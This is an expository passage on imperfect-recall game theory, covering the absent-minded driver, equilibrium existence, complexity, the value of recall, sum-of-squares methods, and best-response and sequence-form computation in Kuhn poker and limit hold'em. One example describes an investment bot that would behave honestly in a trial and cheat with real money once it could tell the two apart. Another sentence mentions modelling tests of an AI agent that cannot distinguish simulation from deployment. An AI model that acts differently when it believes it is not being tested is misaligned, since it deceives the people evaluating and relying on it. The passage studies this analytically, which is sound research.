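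Counting visits also has a strange consequence, which *The Forgetful Passenger* (Aumann, Hart and Perry, 1997) explains. A passenger rides in a car that leaves the highway with probability 1/2 at each of two indistinguishable intersections. At the start, the probability of reaching the end of the road is 1/4. At an intersection, the passenger puts it at 1/3, despite having learned nothing. A $30 ticket that pays $100 at the end of the road loses $5 on average at the start but seems to gain $3.33 at an intersection. Both valuations are correct. A passenger who buys a ticket at every intersection earns $5 on average, because he holds two tickets whenever the car reaches the end but only one if it leaves at the first intersection.

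Later work has adopted the test that Aumann and his co-authors defend. A strategy that passes it at every information set is called a CDT equilibrium. The name comes from causal decision theory, because the test assumes that a deviation now does not cause a change elsewhere. Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018), in *On Equilibria in Games with Imperfect Recall*, extended the approach to several players and proved that every finite game has equilibria of this kind. This is useful because ordinary equilibria in behavioural strategies may not exist.

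### A penalty kick without an equilibrium

The mixed equilibrium that Nash's theorem provides may be of little use to forgetful players, who would have to remember which plan they drew. According to Piccione and Rubinstein, Isbell and Kuhn had already found that a game may have no equilibrium when players can use only behavioural strategies. *Existence of Nash equilibria in finite extensive form games with imperfect recall* (Wichardt, 2008) gave the counterexample that recent papers use.

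*Certifying Concavity and Monotonicity in Games via Sum-of-Squares Hierarchies* (2025) recasts the absent-minded driver problem as a penalty kick. The striker chooses left or right twice and forgets the first choice before making the second. If the two choices differ, the ball misses the goal. If they match, the ball goes to that side. The goalkeeper dives left or right without seeing either choice. Suppose the striker wins 1 for a goal and loses 1 for a save or a miss, with the opposite payoffs for the goalkeeper.

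If the goalkeeper dives left more than half the time, the striker's only best response is "right, right", and the goalkeeper should then always dive right. The same argument applies with the sides swapped if the goalkeeper favours the right. If the goalkeeper dives each way half the time, the striker averages 0 when the striker's two choices match and −1 when they differ, so they must always match. As the two-decision example showed, a behavioural strategy can do this only by always choosing left or always choosing right. The goalkeeper should then always dive to that side. Therefore, no pair of behavioural strategies is an equilibrium.

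With a mixed strategy, the striker can toss a coin between "left, left" and "right, right" and average 0 against any goalkeeper. With a behavioural strategy, the striker can guarantee at most −1/2, by tossing a fair coin at each decision and missing half the time. The goalkeeper cannot hold the striker below 0, because diving left and right equally often allows exactly 0 and favouring either side allows more. If the game had an equilibrium in behavioural strategies, the striker's guarantee of −1/2 would equal the goalkeeper's limit of 0, so it has none.

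### Best responses for a forgetful player

Finding a best response to fixed opponents is a one-player problem, because the opponents' moves become chance moves with known probabilities. With perfect recall, a backward pass from the last decisions can solve it one information set at a time, because the player's own factor πᵢ(h) is the same for every history in a set. If the player forgets, πᵢ(h) can differ between histories in the same set. The best action then depends on earlier choices that the backward pass has not reached yet.

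Suppose the earlier player, who chooses left or right twice, gets 1 for "left, left", 2 for "right, right" and 0 for a mismatch. Changing either choice alone in "left, left" lowers the payoff to 0. The player therefore cannot improve this strategy at a single information set, yet it gives only half the maximum payoff. Piccione and Rubinstein give an example of the same form. They note that with perfect recall, a strategy is optimal if the player cannot gain at any information set by changing only the action there.

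Trying every pure strategy would avoid the trap but takes exponential time. Daphne Koller and Nimrod Megiddo proved in 1992 that the problem is NP-hard even for one player, so no algorithm solves every case in polynomial time unless P = NP. A short construction shows why by turning a list of clauses such as "A or not B or C", where each letter can be true or false, into a game. Chance picks a clause, and the player then states a truth value for each of its three letters in turn. At each step the player sees only the current letter and has forgotten the clause and the earlier answers. The player wins 1 if the answers make the clause true.

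A pure strategy in this game assigns one truth value to every letter and earns the share of clauses that the assignment makes true. The player can therefore earn 1 exactly when some assignment satisfies all the clauses, and deciding whether one exists is a classic NP-complete problem. Approximation is also hard. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) states that for any constant ε below 1/8, it is NP-complete to tell whether a player can earn a target v or can earn at most v − ε. In the clause game, random answers earn 7/8 on average, so the difficulty is only in earning more than that.

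Absentmindedness makes the one-player problem harder. *A Bridge between Polynomial Optimization and Games with Imperfect Recall* (2020) shows that the problem is then complete for the class ∃ℝ, which means it is equivalent to deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. Without absentmindedness, one can check a proposed pure strategy quickly, but an absentminded player may need exact probabilities, as the driver does, and these can be roots of complicated polynomials.

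### A-loss recall and well-formed games

Some kinds of forgetting don't make a best response harder to find. A player has A-loss recall if every loss of memory comes from forgetting the player's own actions. Formally, for any two histories in an information set, the player's lists of earlier information sets and actions are either identical or first differ in the action taken at the same information set. Gimbert, Paul and Srivathsan (2025) describe such a player as remembering where a move took place but not what it was. The two-decision game has A-loss recall, but the clause game does not, because its player forgets what chance did.

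A best response under A-loss recall can be computed in polynomial time. One can give the player perfect recall, find an optimal pure strategy by the backward pass, and then use that strategy in the original game. This works because the pasts merged in an information set differ in the player's own actions, which a player following a pure plan can infer from the plan. In the two-decision game the optimal plan is "right, right", and a player who knows the plan does not need to remember the first move.

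This reasoning relies on a pure strategy, so it does not carry over to equilibria. The penalty kick also has A-loss recall but has no behavioural equilibrium. According to *Solution Concepts in A-Loss Recall Games* (2016), a game with A-loss recall has a behavioural equilibrium if the version with perfect recall has an equilibrium that prescribes the same behaviour wherever the forgetful player cannot tell the difference. The penalty kick violates this condition because the striker with perfect recall must shoot left after left and right after right. Gimbert and colleagues report that finding the best payoff a player can guarantee in a zero-sum game takes polynomial time when that player has perfect recall and the opponent has A-loss recall, but is NP-hard when the roles are exchanged.

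Their own contribution is to convert other games with forgetful players into A-loss ones. In their main example, Alice and Bob form a team. Someone rolls a three-sided die marked 0, 1 and 2, and then each of them chooses heads or tails. They win if their choices match on an even roll or differ on an odd one. Alice can tell a 2 from the other rolls. Bob chooses after her and sees neither the roll nor her choice. If we treat the team as one player, it forgets whether the roll was a 2 between the two choices, so it lacks A-loss recall. But the probability of an outcome is a product, so the order of the choices doesn't affect it. If Bob chooses first, the combined player forgets only Bob's choice, which A-loss recall allows.

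Gimbert and colleagues give an algorithm that finds such a reordering, or determines that none exists, in time proportional to the size of the tree. They also prove that every game without absentmindedness has an equivalent A-loss version, though its tree may be larger. One construction makes the player choose an action at every information set in a fixed order, whether or not the original game would have reached that set. With n information sets of two actions each, this requires 2ⁿ combinations. They show that exponential growth is sometimes unavoidable by constructing trees of size about n² whose smallest A-loss equivalents have size of order 2ⁿ.

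Well-formed games, which Marc Lanctot and colleagues introduced in 2012, allow a player to forget chance moves that no longer matter. Roughly, histories that the player confuses must have matching continuations, with payoffs and probabilities that agree up to a constant factor. For example, a player who rolls two dice can forget the individual rolls if only their total affects the rest of the game. The best action is then the same for all the histories that the player confuses. In these games, the player's average regret is still guaranteed to shrink to zero under counterfactual regret minimisation, a learning method that adjusts the strategy at each information set separately. Later versions of the definition allow small mismatches in payoffs and chance probabilities, but the guarantee then includes a corresponding error. This is useful for poker programs, which often shrink the game by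 discarding details of earlier rounds.

### Teams as one forgetful player

Like Alice and Bob, any team whose members share the same payoffs but cannot communicate during the game is equivalent to a single player who forgets one member's information when the next member acts. A mixed strategy corresponds to a plan the members agree before the game, including any joint coin tosses. With a behavioural strategy, the members randomise independently. Two strikers who each make one of the choices in the penalty kick can match their choices every time if they have tossed a coin together in the dressing room. Bridge partners and colluding poker players are also teams of this kind.

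Carminati, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient representations for team and imperfect-recall equilibrium computation*, convert such games into games with perfect recall. They assume that players always know how many moves have occurred, which excludes absentmindedness. In the new game, which they call the belief game, an imaginary coordinator sees only what all team members know in common, and tells each member what to do for every piece of private information they might have. The coordinator never forgets, so any standard method for games with perfect recall can solve the belief game.

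The difficulty is that the belief game can have on the order of b^(dk) histories, where b is the largest number of actions at any node, d is the depth of the tree, and k measures how much the player can forget or, equivalently, how unevenly the team's information is spread. Many of these histories lead to the same shared belief, and Carminati and colleagues merge them into a network, the team belief DAG. Its size is at most about N(b + 1)^(k+1), where N is the number of nodes in the original tree. Ignoring constant factors, for b = 2, d = 10, k = 3 and N = 1,000, the first expression is about a billion and the second is 81,000.

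They also prove that some dependence on b is unavoidable under the exponential time hypothesis, a standard assumption that satisfiability problems need exponential time: no algorithm can confine the difficulty to a factor that depends on k alone. In experiments on standard team games, computing equilibria with the network was much faster than with earlier methods when k was small.

When both sides forget, the choice between mixed and behavioural strategies also affects the complexity. Finding a strategy with the best guaranteed payoff is Δ₂ᵖ-complete for mixed strategies and Σ₂ᵖ-complete for behavioural ones. Both classes lie one level above NP, and the behavioural problem is harder under the usual assumptions.

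### What memory is worth

Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024), in *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, measure how much a player loses by forgetting. They define the value of recall as what the player earns with perfect recall divided by what the same player earns without it. To give the player perfect recall, they split the information sets just enough that the player remembers everything once known but learns nothing new. In one of their examples, a forgetful player earns at most 2/3, the same player with perfect recall earns 3/2, and a player who can also see a hidden chance move earns 2. The value of recall is therefore 3/2 ÷ 2/3 = 9/4, which excludes the further gain from 3/2 to 2 because that comes from new information. With perfect recall, the absent-minded driver would get home every time and earn 4 instead of 4/3, so the value of recall is 3.

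For a player without opponents, Berker and colleagues trace the entire loss from forgetting to absentmindedness and chance. In a game with neither, such as the two-decision game that pays 2 for "right, right", perfect recall would not raise the player's best payoff. To bound the effect of absentmindedness, they calculate the highest probability with which the player can reach a given leaf. If the path to that leaf visits an information set several times, the player should choose each action there with probability equal to its share of the path's actions at that set. Reaching home requires one "continue" and one "exit", so the coefficient is 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4. Reaching the motel requires only "continue", so its coefficient is 1. Multiplying each coefficient by the leaf's payoff gives 1 in both cases. The bound is the highest payoff divided by the largest such product, 4 ÷ 1 = 4, while the true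 ratio is 3.

In other games the bound is exact. Suppose a player with no memory must choose left n/2 times and then right n/2 times to win 1, and gets 0 after any error. Tossing a coin each time is optimal and succeeds with probability 2⁻ⁿ, so the value of recall is 2ⁿ. The loss is smaller in Berker and colleagues' corresponding example for chance. Chance picks one of n equally likely outcomes, and the player must name it twice but has forgotten it by the second time. The player wins with probability 1/n, so the value of recall is n. Berker and colleagues also prove that the product of the two bounds holds for games with both kinds of forgetting.

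When there is an opponent, a player's better memory can hurt both players. In one of their games, Alice decides whether to trust an investment bot called Bobble, which acts first in a free trial and then with her money. If Bobble cheats in the trial, the game ends and Alice receives a small compensation. If it cheats later, it keeps everything. When Bobble cannot tell the trial from the real investment, its best strategy is to cooperate in both, because trying to cheat would probably end the game in the trial. Alice can therefore trust it, and both profit. With perfect recall, Bobble would cooperate in the trial and then take the money. Alice foresees this and walks away, so both are worse off. Berker and colleagues prove that the loss from perfect recall can be arbitrarily large for every player.

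Calculating the value of recall is NP-hard, even for one player. Deciding which memories to restore is also NP-hard when a designer can restore only some of them, even with an oracle that gives optimal strategies for any version of the game.

### Solving the polynomial directly

Expected payoffs under behavioural strategies are sums of products of action probabilities, so they are polynomials. The driver's is 4x − 3x², with a square because of the absentmindedness. Zheng, Sim and Varvitsiotis (2026), in *Solving Imperfect-Recall Games via Sum-of-Squares Optimization*, use this to apply a standard technique for maximising polynomials. To prove that no strategy earns more than t, it suffices to write t − u(x) as a sum of squares, plus terms that cannot be negative for valid probabilities. For the driver, a single square is enough:

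4/3 − (4x − 3x²) = 3(x − 2/3)².

The right-hand side is never negative, so 4/3 is an upper bound. It is zero at x = 2/3, so the driver can achieve this bound. A computer can search for such expressions with semidefinite programming, a form of convex optimisation. Each successive level of the method allows polynomials of higher degree, which gives tighter bounds but much larger programs.

Zheng and colleagues prove that the bounds converge to the true optimum for every one-player game, and that for almost all games they reach it at a finite level. Without absentmindedness they always do, at a level that depends on the number of information sets. For a class of games with suitably concave payoffs, including the driver's, the first level is enough. With several players, a related procedure converges to a behavioural equilibrium or certifies that none exists, as in the penalty kick. These findings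 are consistent with the hardness results because the programs can be enormous at the required level.

Tewolde and colleagues tested solution methods on 61 one-player problems. Some are random, and others model the testing of an AI agent that cannot tell a simulation from real use, or a system that must find members of a group while deleting private data about everyone else. Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the global optimum when it finishes, converged only on tiny instances, so Tewolde and colleagues looked instead for CDT equilibria, points where no small change in the probabilities at any information set increases the payoff to first order.

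The usual method for this is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the strategy a small step in the direction that raises the payoff fastest and then restores valid probabilities. Tewolde and colleagues compared it with regret matching, a method from zero-sum games. Regret matching keeps a running total for each action of how much better it would have done than the current strategy, and chooses actions in proportion to the positive totals. It has no step size to tune, and it typically converged orders of magnitude faster. Its strategies earned at least as much and often more. Neither method guarantees the best strategy. In the two-decision game, for example, "left, left" is a CDT equilibrium, so an algorithm that starts there stays there and earns 1 instead of 2.

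## Computing an exact best response in Kuhn poker

A player with perfect recall can find a best response by working backwards from their last decisions, and Kuhn poker is small enough to do this by hand. Without perfect recall, finding a best response can be NP-hard.

In the example below, player 2 departs from equilibrium only in how often they bluff. After a check, player 2 always bets a King, never bets a Queen, and bets a Jack with probability b, which would be 1/3 in equilibrium. After a bet, player 2 always calls with a King, always folds a Jack, and calls with a Queen with probability 1/3. Player 1 knows this strategy and wants the most profitable reply.

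### From a forest to a single-player problem

Because of perfect recall, each information set has a single list of the player's earlier information sets and actions, and the last entry is the set's only immediate predecessor. Linking each set to its predecessor gives a forest, a collection of separate trees. *Team Decision Problems with Classical and Quantum Signals* (2011) reaches the same result by defining perfect recall differently, as the condition that a plan allows either every history in an information set or none of them. The proof of Kuhn's theorem relies on this property. The paper's derivation also requires every decision to offer a real choice. *Simple Uncoupled No-Regret Learning Dynamics for Extensive-Form Correlated Equilibrium* (2021) extends the forest to the player's action sequences.

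In Kuhn poker, player 1's information sets form a forest of three trees, one per card. Each tree has two nodes: the opening decision and the decision after player 1 checks and player 2 bets. For example, the Queen's tree is B followed by E. Player 2 acts at most once in a hand, so player 2's six information sets are isolated nodes. If player 1 forgot the card after checking, the later decision would have three predecessors, and player 1's information sets would no longer form a forest.

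Between decisions, a player only observes what happens. The lecture notes *15-888 Computational Game Solving* (2021) therefore add observation points to the diagram. Player 1 sees a Jack, Queen or King at the first, and there is another after each of player 1's checks, where player 2 either checks or bets. *Minimizing Weighted Counterfactual Regret with Optimistic Online Mirror Descent* (2024) also joins the three trees at a dummy decision called "start", so it counts seven decision nodes for player 1 instead of six.

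Once the opponents' strategies are fixed, every observation has a known probability, and the player faces a single-player decision problem. If player 1 checks a Queen, player 2 holds the Jack or the King with probability 1/2 each. If player 2 always bets the King and bets the Jack with probability b = 1/2, player 1 faces a bet with probability 1/2 · 1/2 + 1/2 · 1 = 3/4. With probability 1/4, player 2 checks the Jack and player 1 wins the showdown.

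Schmid (2021), in *Search in Imperfect Information Games*, points out that with hidden information, the best move depends on what the opponent has done before as well as what they will do next, unlike in games such as chess, where only the opponent's future play matters. The opponent's earlier play matters because it determines how likely each history in the information set is. At E, player 2 has no moves left, but player 1's choice between calling and folding depends entirely on how often player 2 bluffs.

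### The backward pass

*Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* (Johanson, Waugh and colleagues, 2011) describes the conventional algorithm as a single walk over the tree. On the way down, the algorithm passes along π₋ᵢ(h), the probability that chance and the other players contribute to reaching each history. At a leaf z, it multiplies this probability by player i's payoff. On the way back up, it adds the results at observation points and takes the best action at player i's decisions.

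For an information set I and an action a, the value is

V(I, a) = Σ π₋ᵢ(z) uᵢ(z) + Σ V(I′),

where the first sum covers the leaves that play can reach after a without another decision by player i, and the second covers the information sets I′ at which player i may act next. The value of the set is

V(I) = maxₐ V(I, a).

At the root, the algorithm adds up the values of player i's first information sets and of any leaves reached without player i acting. The total is the best-response value bᵢ(σ₋ᵢ).

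The weights exclude player i's own probabilities. With perfect recall, including them would multiply the value of every action at I by the same number. That number is zero at information sets that the player's current strategy never reaches, so every action there would have value zero, and the algorithm could not determine whether changing the strategy to reach them would increase the player's expected payoff.

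The values are unnormalised because the algorithm does not divide them by the probability of reaching I. Dividing would turn them into ordinary expected payoffs but would not change the ranking of actions, since every action at I has the same divisor. Schmid describes the calculation with transition probabilities, such as the 3/4 above. That version computes the expected payoff once the player is at I, then multiplies it by the probability of reaching I, which gives the same total.

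The algorithm always finds a pure best response, since it picks one action at each information set and can break ties arbitrarily. For Player 1, it makes six choices instead of comparing all 64 pure strategies. Its running time is proportional to the size of the tree. Game theorists have used the method since at least 1972, when Robert Wilson included it in an algorithm for finding equilibria. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) compute exact exploitability in under two minutes for games with millions of information sets, though the largest poker games need further shortcuts.

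### A Queen facing a bet

To keep the fractions simple, we start from the moment player 1 sees their card, when each of the two cards the opponent may hold has probability 1/2. We leave the 1/3 probability of player 1 getting any particular card until the end.

At E, player 1 has checked a Queen and player 2 has bet. The history with the Jack has weight b/2, and the history with the King has weight 1/2. Calling wins 2 chips against the Jack and loses 2 against the King, while folding loses 1 against either:

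V(E, call) = (b/2) · 2 + (1/2) · (−2) = b − 1

V(E, fold) = (b/2) · (−1) + (1/2) · (−1) = −(b + 1)/2

Calling is better than folding when b − 1 > −(b + 1)/2, that is, when b > 1/3. At the equilibrium rate of 1/3, the two actions are equally good.

Now let b = 1/2. The weights are 1/4 for the Jack and 1/2 for the King.

| Player 2's card | Weight | Call | Fold | Weight × call | Weight × fold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
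| Jack | 1/4 | +2 | −1 | +1/2 | −1/4 |
| King | 1/2 | −2 | −1 | −1 | −1/2 |
| Total | 3/4 | | | −1/2 | −3/4 |

Player 1 should call, which has a weighted value of −1/2. Dividing by the total weight of 3/4 gives Player 1's expected payoff when facing this decision, which is −2/3 for calling and −1 for folding.

The next step is the opening decision B. If player 1 checks, there is a 1/4 chance of a showdown against the Jack, worth +1, and E contributes −1/2, so checking is worth 1/4 − 1/2 = −1/4. If player 1 bets, the Jack folds and the King calls, so betting is worth 1/2 · 1 + 1/2 · (−2) = −1/2, and player 1 should check.

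The same calculation for the other cards completes the best response:

| Player 1's decision | Check or fold | Bet or call | Best action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack, facing a bet | −1/2 | −1 | fold |
| Queen, facing a bet (E) | −3/4 | −1/2 | call |
| King, facing a bet | −1/4 | +1/2 | call |
| Jack, opening | −1 | −1 | either |
| Queen, opening (B) | −1/4 | −1/2 | check |
| King, opening | +5/4 | +7/6 | check |

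The extra bluffs also change player 1's opening decision with a King. In equilibrium, checking and betting both earn 7/6. If player 2 bluffs more often, checking becomes better because it gives player 2 the chance to bluff.

The best values at the three opening decisions are −1, −1/4 and 5/4. They add up to 0, so player 1 breaks even, compared with a loss of 1/18 of a chip per hand in equilibrium. Repeating the calculation for a general b gives a best-response value of

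(1 − 6b)/18 if b ≤ 1/3, and (2b − 1)/6 if b ≥ 1/3.

At b = 0 this value is +1/18, the earlier result for a player 2 who never bluffs. As b increases, the value falls to −1/18 at b = 1/3 and then rises to 1/6 when player 2 bets every Jack.

### Exploitability takes two passes

Computing exploitability also requires player 2's best response to player 1. Suppose that player 1 always checks, then calls a bet with a King and folds a Jack or Queen. This strategy differs from the γ = 0 equilibrium strategy only in never calling with a Queen.

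Player 2 should now bluff with every Jack. A bluff wins 1 chip from the Queen and loses 2 to the King, for an expected value of 1/2 − 1 = −1/2, whereas checking always loses the 1-chip ante. With a Queen, a bet is again worth −1/2, and a check is worth 0 because it wins and loses equally often. With a King, both actions earn 1, since player 1 holds a Jack or Queen and folds to a bet. The best values for the three cards sum to 1/2, and each card is equally likely, so the best-response value is 1/6.

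The earlier pass gave a best-response value of 0 against the player 2 who bluffs half the time. The two values sum to 1/6, so the exploitability of this pair is 1/12. Johanson and colleagues also define the exploitability of one player's strategy as the amount by which its worst-case payoff falls short of the value of the game. By this measure, player 1's exploitability is 1/6 − 1/18 = 1/9 and player 2's is 1/18, which again add up to 1/6.

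### Acting on hidden cards

A common error is to choose the best action at each history and only then add up the values. At E with b = 1/2, this would let player 1 call against the Jack and fold against the King:

1/4 · 2 + 1/2 · (−1) = 0.

The correct value is −1/2. Player 1 cannot carry out this plan, because it requires seeing player 2's card.

The error can only make the result too high. For any set of histories,

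maxₐ Σ V(h, a) ≤ Σ maxₐ V(h, a),

where V(h, a) is the weighted value of action a at history h. The two sides are equal when a single action is best at every history in the set, as with a King facing a bet, where player 1 should always call.

The equilibrium makes a good test for a program. Against player 2's equilibrium strategy, the correct best response earns −1/18. If player 1 could see both cards, the best payoffs would be as follows:

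| Player 1's card | Player 2's card | Best play with both cards visible | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jack | Queen | bet | 0 |
| Jack | King | check, then fold | −1 |
| Queen | Jack | check, then call | +4/3 |
| Queen | King | check, then fold | −1 |
| King | Jack | check, then call | +4/3 |
| King | Queen | bet | +4/3 |

These average +1/3. A program with this error would therefore report that an unexploitable strategy loses a third of a chip per hand.

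Another mistake is to leave out the opponent's reach probability. Player 1 would then treat the Jack and the King as equally likely at E, so calling would seem to break even and folding to lose 1 chip. Player 1 would therefore always call, even against an opponent who never bluffs.

### The sequence form

The backward pass takes the opponent's strategy as input. Finding an equilibrium requires solving for both strategies together, which the sequence form makes practical for players with perfect recall.

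Romanovsky (1962), in *Reduction of a game with complete memory to a matricial game*, first reduced such games to a matrix of manageable size, but English-speaking researchers overlooked the result for decades. Koller and Megiddo (1992) independently found an algorithm that runs in time polynomial in the size of the tree. They used action sequences for one player but still used pure strategies for the other. Von Stengel (1996), in *Efficient Computation of Behavior Strategies*, used sequences for both.

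Player 1 has thirteen sequences in Kuhn poker: the empty one, written ∅, and four for each card (bet; check; check and call; check and fold). The sequence form assigns each sequence s a number x(s), the product of the player's own action probabilities along it. For the Queen, the numbers must satisfy

x(∅) = 1

x(bet) + x(check) = x(∅)

x(check, call) + x(check, fold) = x(check),

and none of them may be negative. These are flow constraints, like those for water in a network of pipes: what enters an information set must leave it through the actions there. The Jack and the King have similar equations, so player 1 has seven in all. As *Last-iterate Convergence in Extensive-Form Games* (2021) explains, x(s) is the probability of taking the actions in s if chance and the opponent allow it. The opening numbers for each card therefore add up to 1, even though player 1 gets that card only a third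 of the time.

The behavioural probability of a call at E is x(check, call) divided by x(check), as in the conversion formula for Kuhn's theorem. The division requires perfect recall because, without it, an information set could follow several different sequences, and there would be no single number to divide by.

A player has one sequence for each action at each information set, plus the empty sequence, so the number of sequences never exceeds the number of nodes in the tree. Kuhn merged pure strategies that never differ in play, but the number of merged strategies can still exceed this bound. Von Stengel, in *Extensive Games and the Sequence Form*, gives a family of trees in which it grows exponentially with the square root of the number of nodes.

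Let y be the corresponding list for player 2, who also has thirteen sequences. Player 1's expected payoff is

xᵀAy = Σ x(s) · A(s, t) · y(t), summed over all pairs of sequences s and t.

Each entry A(s, t) is the payoff at the leaf reached by sequences s and t, multiplied by the probability of the chance moves leading to it. If several leaves share the same pair of sequences, the entry is the sum over them. For "check a Queen, then call" and "bet a Jack after a check", the entry is 2 · 1/6 = 1/3. The matrix for Kuhn poker has 169 entries, but only 30 are nonzero, one for each terminal history. The expected payoff is bilinear, meaning that it is linear in each of x and y when the other is fixed.

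### A linear program for the equilibrium

A linear program maximises or minimises a linear expression subject to linear equations and inequalities. With y fixed, player 1's best response solves one:

maximise xᵀ(Ay), subject to Ex = e and x ≥ 0.

Here the matrix E holds the coefficients of the flow constraints, and e is their right-hand side, a 1 followed by zeros. Every linear program has a dual, a second program with the same optimal value. This one is

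minimise u₀, subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay.

The dual has one variable for each of player 1's information sets, plus u₀ for the root. The inequalities that involve the Queen's information sets are

u_E ≥ (Ay)(check, call)

u_E ≥ (Ay)(check, fold)

u_B ≥ (Ay)(bet)

u_B ≥ (Ay)(check) + u_E

u₀ ≥ u_B + the variables for the other two opening decisions.

The backward pass gives the smallest values that satisfy them by taking the larger of the two action values at each set. Against the player 2 who bluffs half the time, u_E = −1/6 and u_B = −1/12. These are a third of the earlier figures because A already includes the chance of getting the Queen. The root value u₀ is still 0.

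Player 2 wants to make player 1's best-response value as small as possible. The dual already minimises, so y can become a variable too:

minimise u₀, subject to Eᵀu ≥ Ay, Fy = f and y ≥ 0,

where Fy = f are player 2's flow constraints. This would not work in the original program, which player 1 maximises while player 2 wants the opposite. For Kuhn poker, the new program has 20 variables, thirteen for y and seven for u. Its solution is player 2's equilibrium strategy, with u₀ = −1/18. If we allow only the bluffing rate b to vary, the program reduces to finding the lowest point of the best-response value calculated above, at b = 1/3.

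The corresponding program for player 1 maximises the payoff that player 1 can guarantee. It has a solution for each γ between 0 and 1, and a solver may return any of them.

The program grows in proportion to the game tree, so a computer can find an equilibrium of a two-player zero-sum game with perfect recall in polynomial time. Billings and colleagues used this approach on simplified versions of Texas hold'em with about ten million positions each. When the game is not zero-sum, minimising the opponent's payoff is not the same as maximising one's own. For that case, von Stengel's slides use a linear complementarity problem, which is also of linear size. Lemke's algorithm, a relative of the simplex method, can solve it to find an equilibrium.

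### Counterfactual best responses

A best response has to be optimal only at information sets it can reach. In the example with b = 1/2, player 1 earns the same by betting a Jack as by checking and then folding. Suppose player 1 bets every Jack but plans to call with a Jack after a check and a bet. Calling there is worth −1 and folding −1/2, but because player 1 never checks a Jack, the complete strategy is still a best response.

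*Solving Imperfect Information Games Using Decomposition* (Burch, Johanson and Bowling, 2013) defines a counterfactual best response as a strategy that maximises counterfactual value at every information set. The counterfactual value of an action is its expected payoff weighted by the probability that chance and the other players allow the set to be reached, as if the player had tried to reach it. The backward pass uses these weights and maximises at every set, so it produces a counterfactual best response, which is always also a best response.

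A solution to the linear program need not specify a complete behavioural strategy. If x(check) = 0 for the Jack, the flow constraints force the values for the later call and fold to be zero as well. Their ratios to x(check) are then 0/0, so the solution does not determine what player 1 would do with the Jack after a check and a bet.

Even a counterfactual best response can be arbitrary at information sets that the opponents' strategies make unreachable. If player 1 always checks, every action player 2 could take after a bet has counterfactual value zero. Player 2 therefore loses nothing by choosing to fold a King there, although folding it would be a blunder if player 1 ever bet.

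Burch and colleagues use counterfactual values to solve a game in pieces. They illustrate why this is difficult with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which player 1 chooses first and player 2 chooses without seeing that choice. In equilibrium, player 1 plays each option a third of the time. If a program discards player 2's strategy to save memory and later recomputes it against player 1's fixed strategy, every reply earns 0 on average, so the program may produce a strategy that always plays rock. Player 1 can then win every time by switching to paper.

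Player 1's counterfactual values for rock, paper and scissors are all 0 against the equilibrium strategy, but 0, 1 and −1 against a player 2 who always plays rock. Burch and colleagues prove that replacing the strategy for part of a game does not increase exploitability if the opponent's counterfactual best-response values at the start of that part are no higher than before. In rock-paper-scissors, the three values always add up to zero, so if none can rise above 0, all three must stay at 0, which only the equal mixture achieves.

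Such a replacement can be found by adding a choice for the opponent at the start of the part that needs solving. The opponent can either stop and collect the old counterfactual value or play on. In an equilibrium of this modified game, playing on is never worth more than stopping, so the new strategy meets the condition. An ordinary best response may not give the right values for stopping. In the Kuhn poker example, player 1's plan to call with a Jack gives that information set a value of −1, although folding there is worth −1/2.

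## Exact best responses in Texas hold'em and other large games

The backward pass visits every history once, which is quick in Kuhn poker. In 2011, Johanson and colleagues put two-player limit Texas hold'em at 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states. At three billion states per second, a computer would need about ten years for one pass, or more than three years using Johanson's later count of 3.2 × 10¹⁷. Poker programs therefore beat professional players before anyone knew how much a perfect opponent could win from them. Johanson and colleagues reorganised the calculation so that it took about a day and still gave the exact answer.

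In limit hold'em, each player receives two private cards. Five public cards follow in three stages: three cards (the flop), one card (the turn) and one more (the river). The players bet fixed amounts before the flop and after each stage.

### Walking the public tree

A public state is what an observer who sees no private cards knows at some point in the game. The public states form a tree much smaller than the game tree, because each state covers every combination of private hands.

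The conventional algorithm handles the player's information sets one at a time. At each, it needs the probability that the opponent would have taken the observed actions with each possible hand. The opponent cannot see the player's cards, so these probabilities are the same whatever the player holds. The faster algorithm looks them up once per public state. It passes a vector of reach probabilities down the tree, one for each of the opponent's hands, and returns a vector of values, one for each of the player's hands. At the player's decisions it takes the best action separately for each hand, and at chance moves and the opponent's decisions it adds the vectors.

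Kuhn poker has nine public states after the deal, four where a player acts and five where the hand ends. Suppose again that after a check, player 2 bets every King, half the Jacks and no Queens. At "check, bet", the vector for player 2's Jack, Queen and King is (1/2, 0, 1). The algorithm uses this vector to compute all three of player 1's values at once. They are −1/2 with a Jack or a Queen and +1/2 with a King, the same as in the calculation by hand.

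In hold'em, a player can have up to 1,326 different hands, so the algorithm can avoid as many as 1,325 of every 1,326 lookups. Each lookup was slow because a strategy could fill many gigabytes on disk. Johanson and colleagues estimate that this change alone made the calculation about 110 times faster.

### Showdowns, suits and parallel work

After the river, 47 unseen cards remain, which make 1,081 possible hands. Comparing each of the player's hands with each of the opponent's would take over a million steps at every showdown. But the result depends only on which hand ranks higher, so the algorithm sorts the hands by strength. To value a hand, it adds up the reach probabilities of the opponent's weaker hands, subtracts those of the stronger hands, and multiplies the result by the stake. Only a few of the opponent's hands switch between the weaker and stronger groups from one hand to the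 next in the sorted list, so the number of steps grows in proportion to the number of hands.

The totals need a correction because the opponent cannot hold a card that the player has. The algorithm subtracts the opponent's hands that contain the player's first card, then those that contain the second. This subtracts the hand made of both cards twice, so the algorithm adds it back once. The result is exact, and in hold'em the evaluation ran 7.7 times faster than comparing every pair of hands.

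The algorithm also reduces computation by using the symmetry between suits. Before the flop, for example, a two of hearts is worth as much as a two of spades. The algorithm evaluates one deal from each group of equivalent deals and multiplies the result by the size of the group. This reduces the 22,100 possible flops to 1,755 and makes the public tree 21.5 times smaller. The method is valid only if the strategy under evaluation also treats equivalent cards alike.

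Finally, separate processors can handle separate branches of the public tree, since the calculation for each branch requires only the opponent's reach probabilities at its starting point. Seven betting sequences lead to the flop, and with 1,755 flops that makes 12,285 branches for each seat, or 24,570 in total. Each branch took about 4.5 minutes, and together they took 76 days of processor time, or just over a day on 72 processors.

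### What a perfect opponent could win

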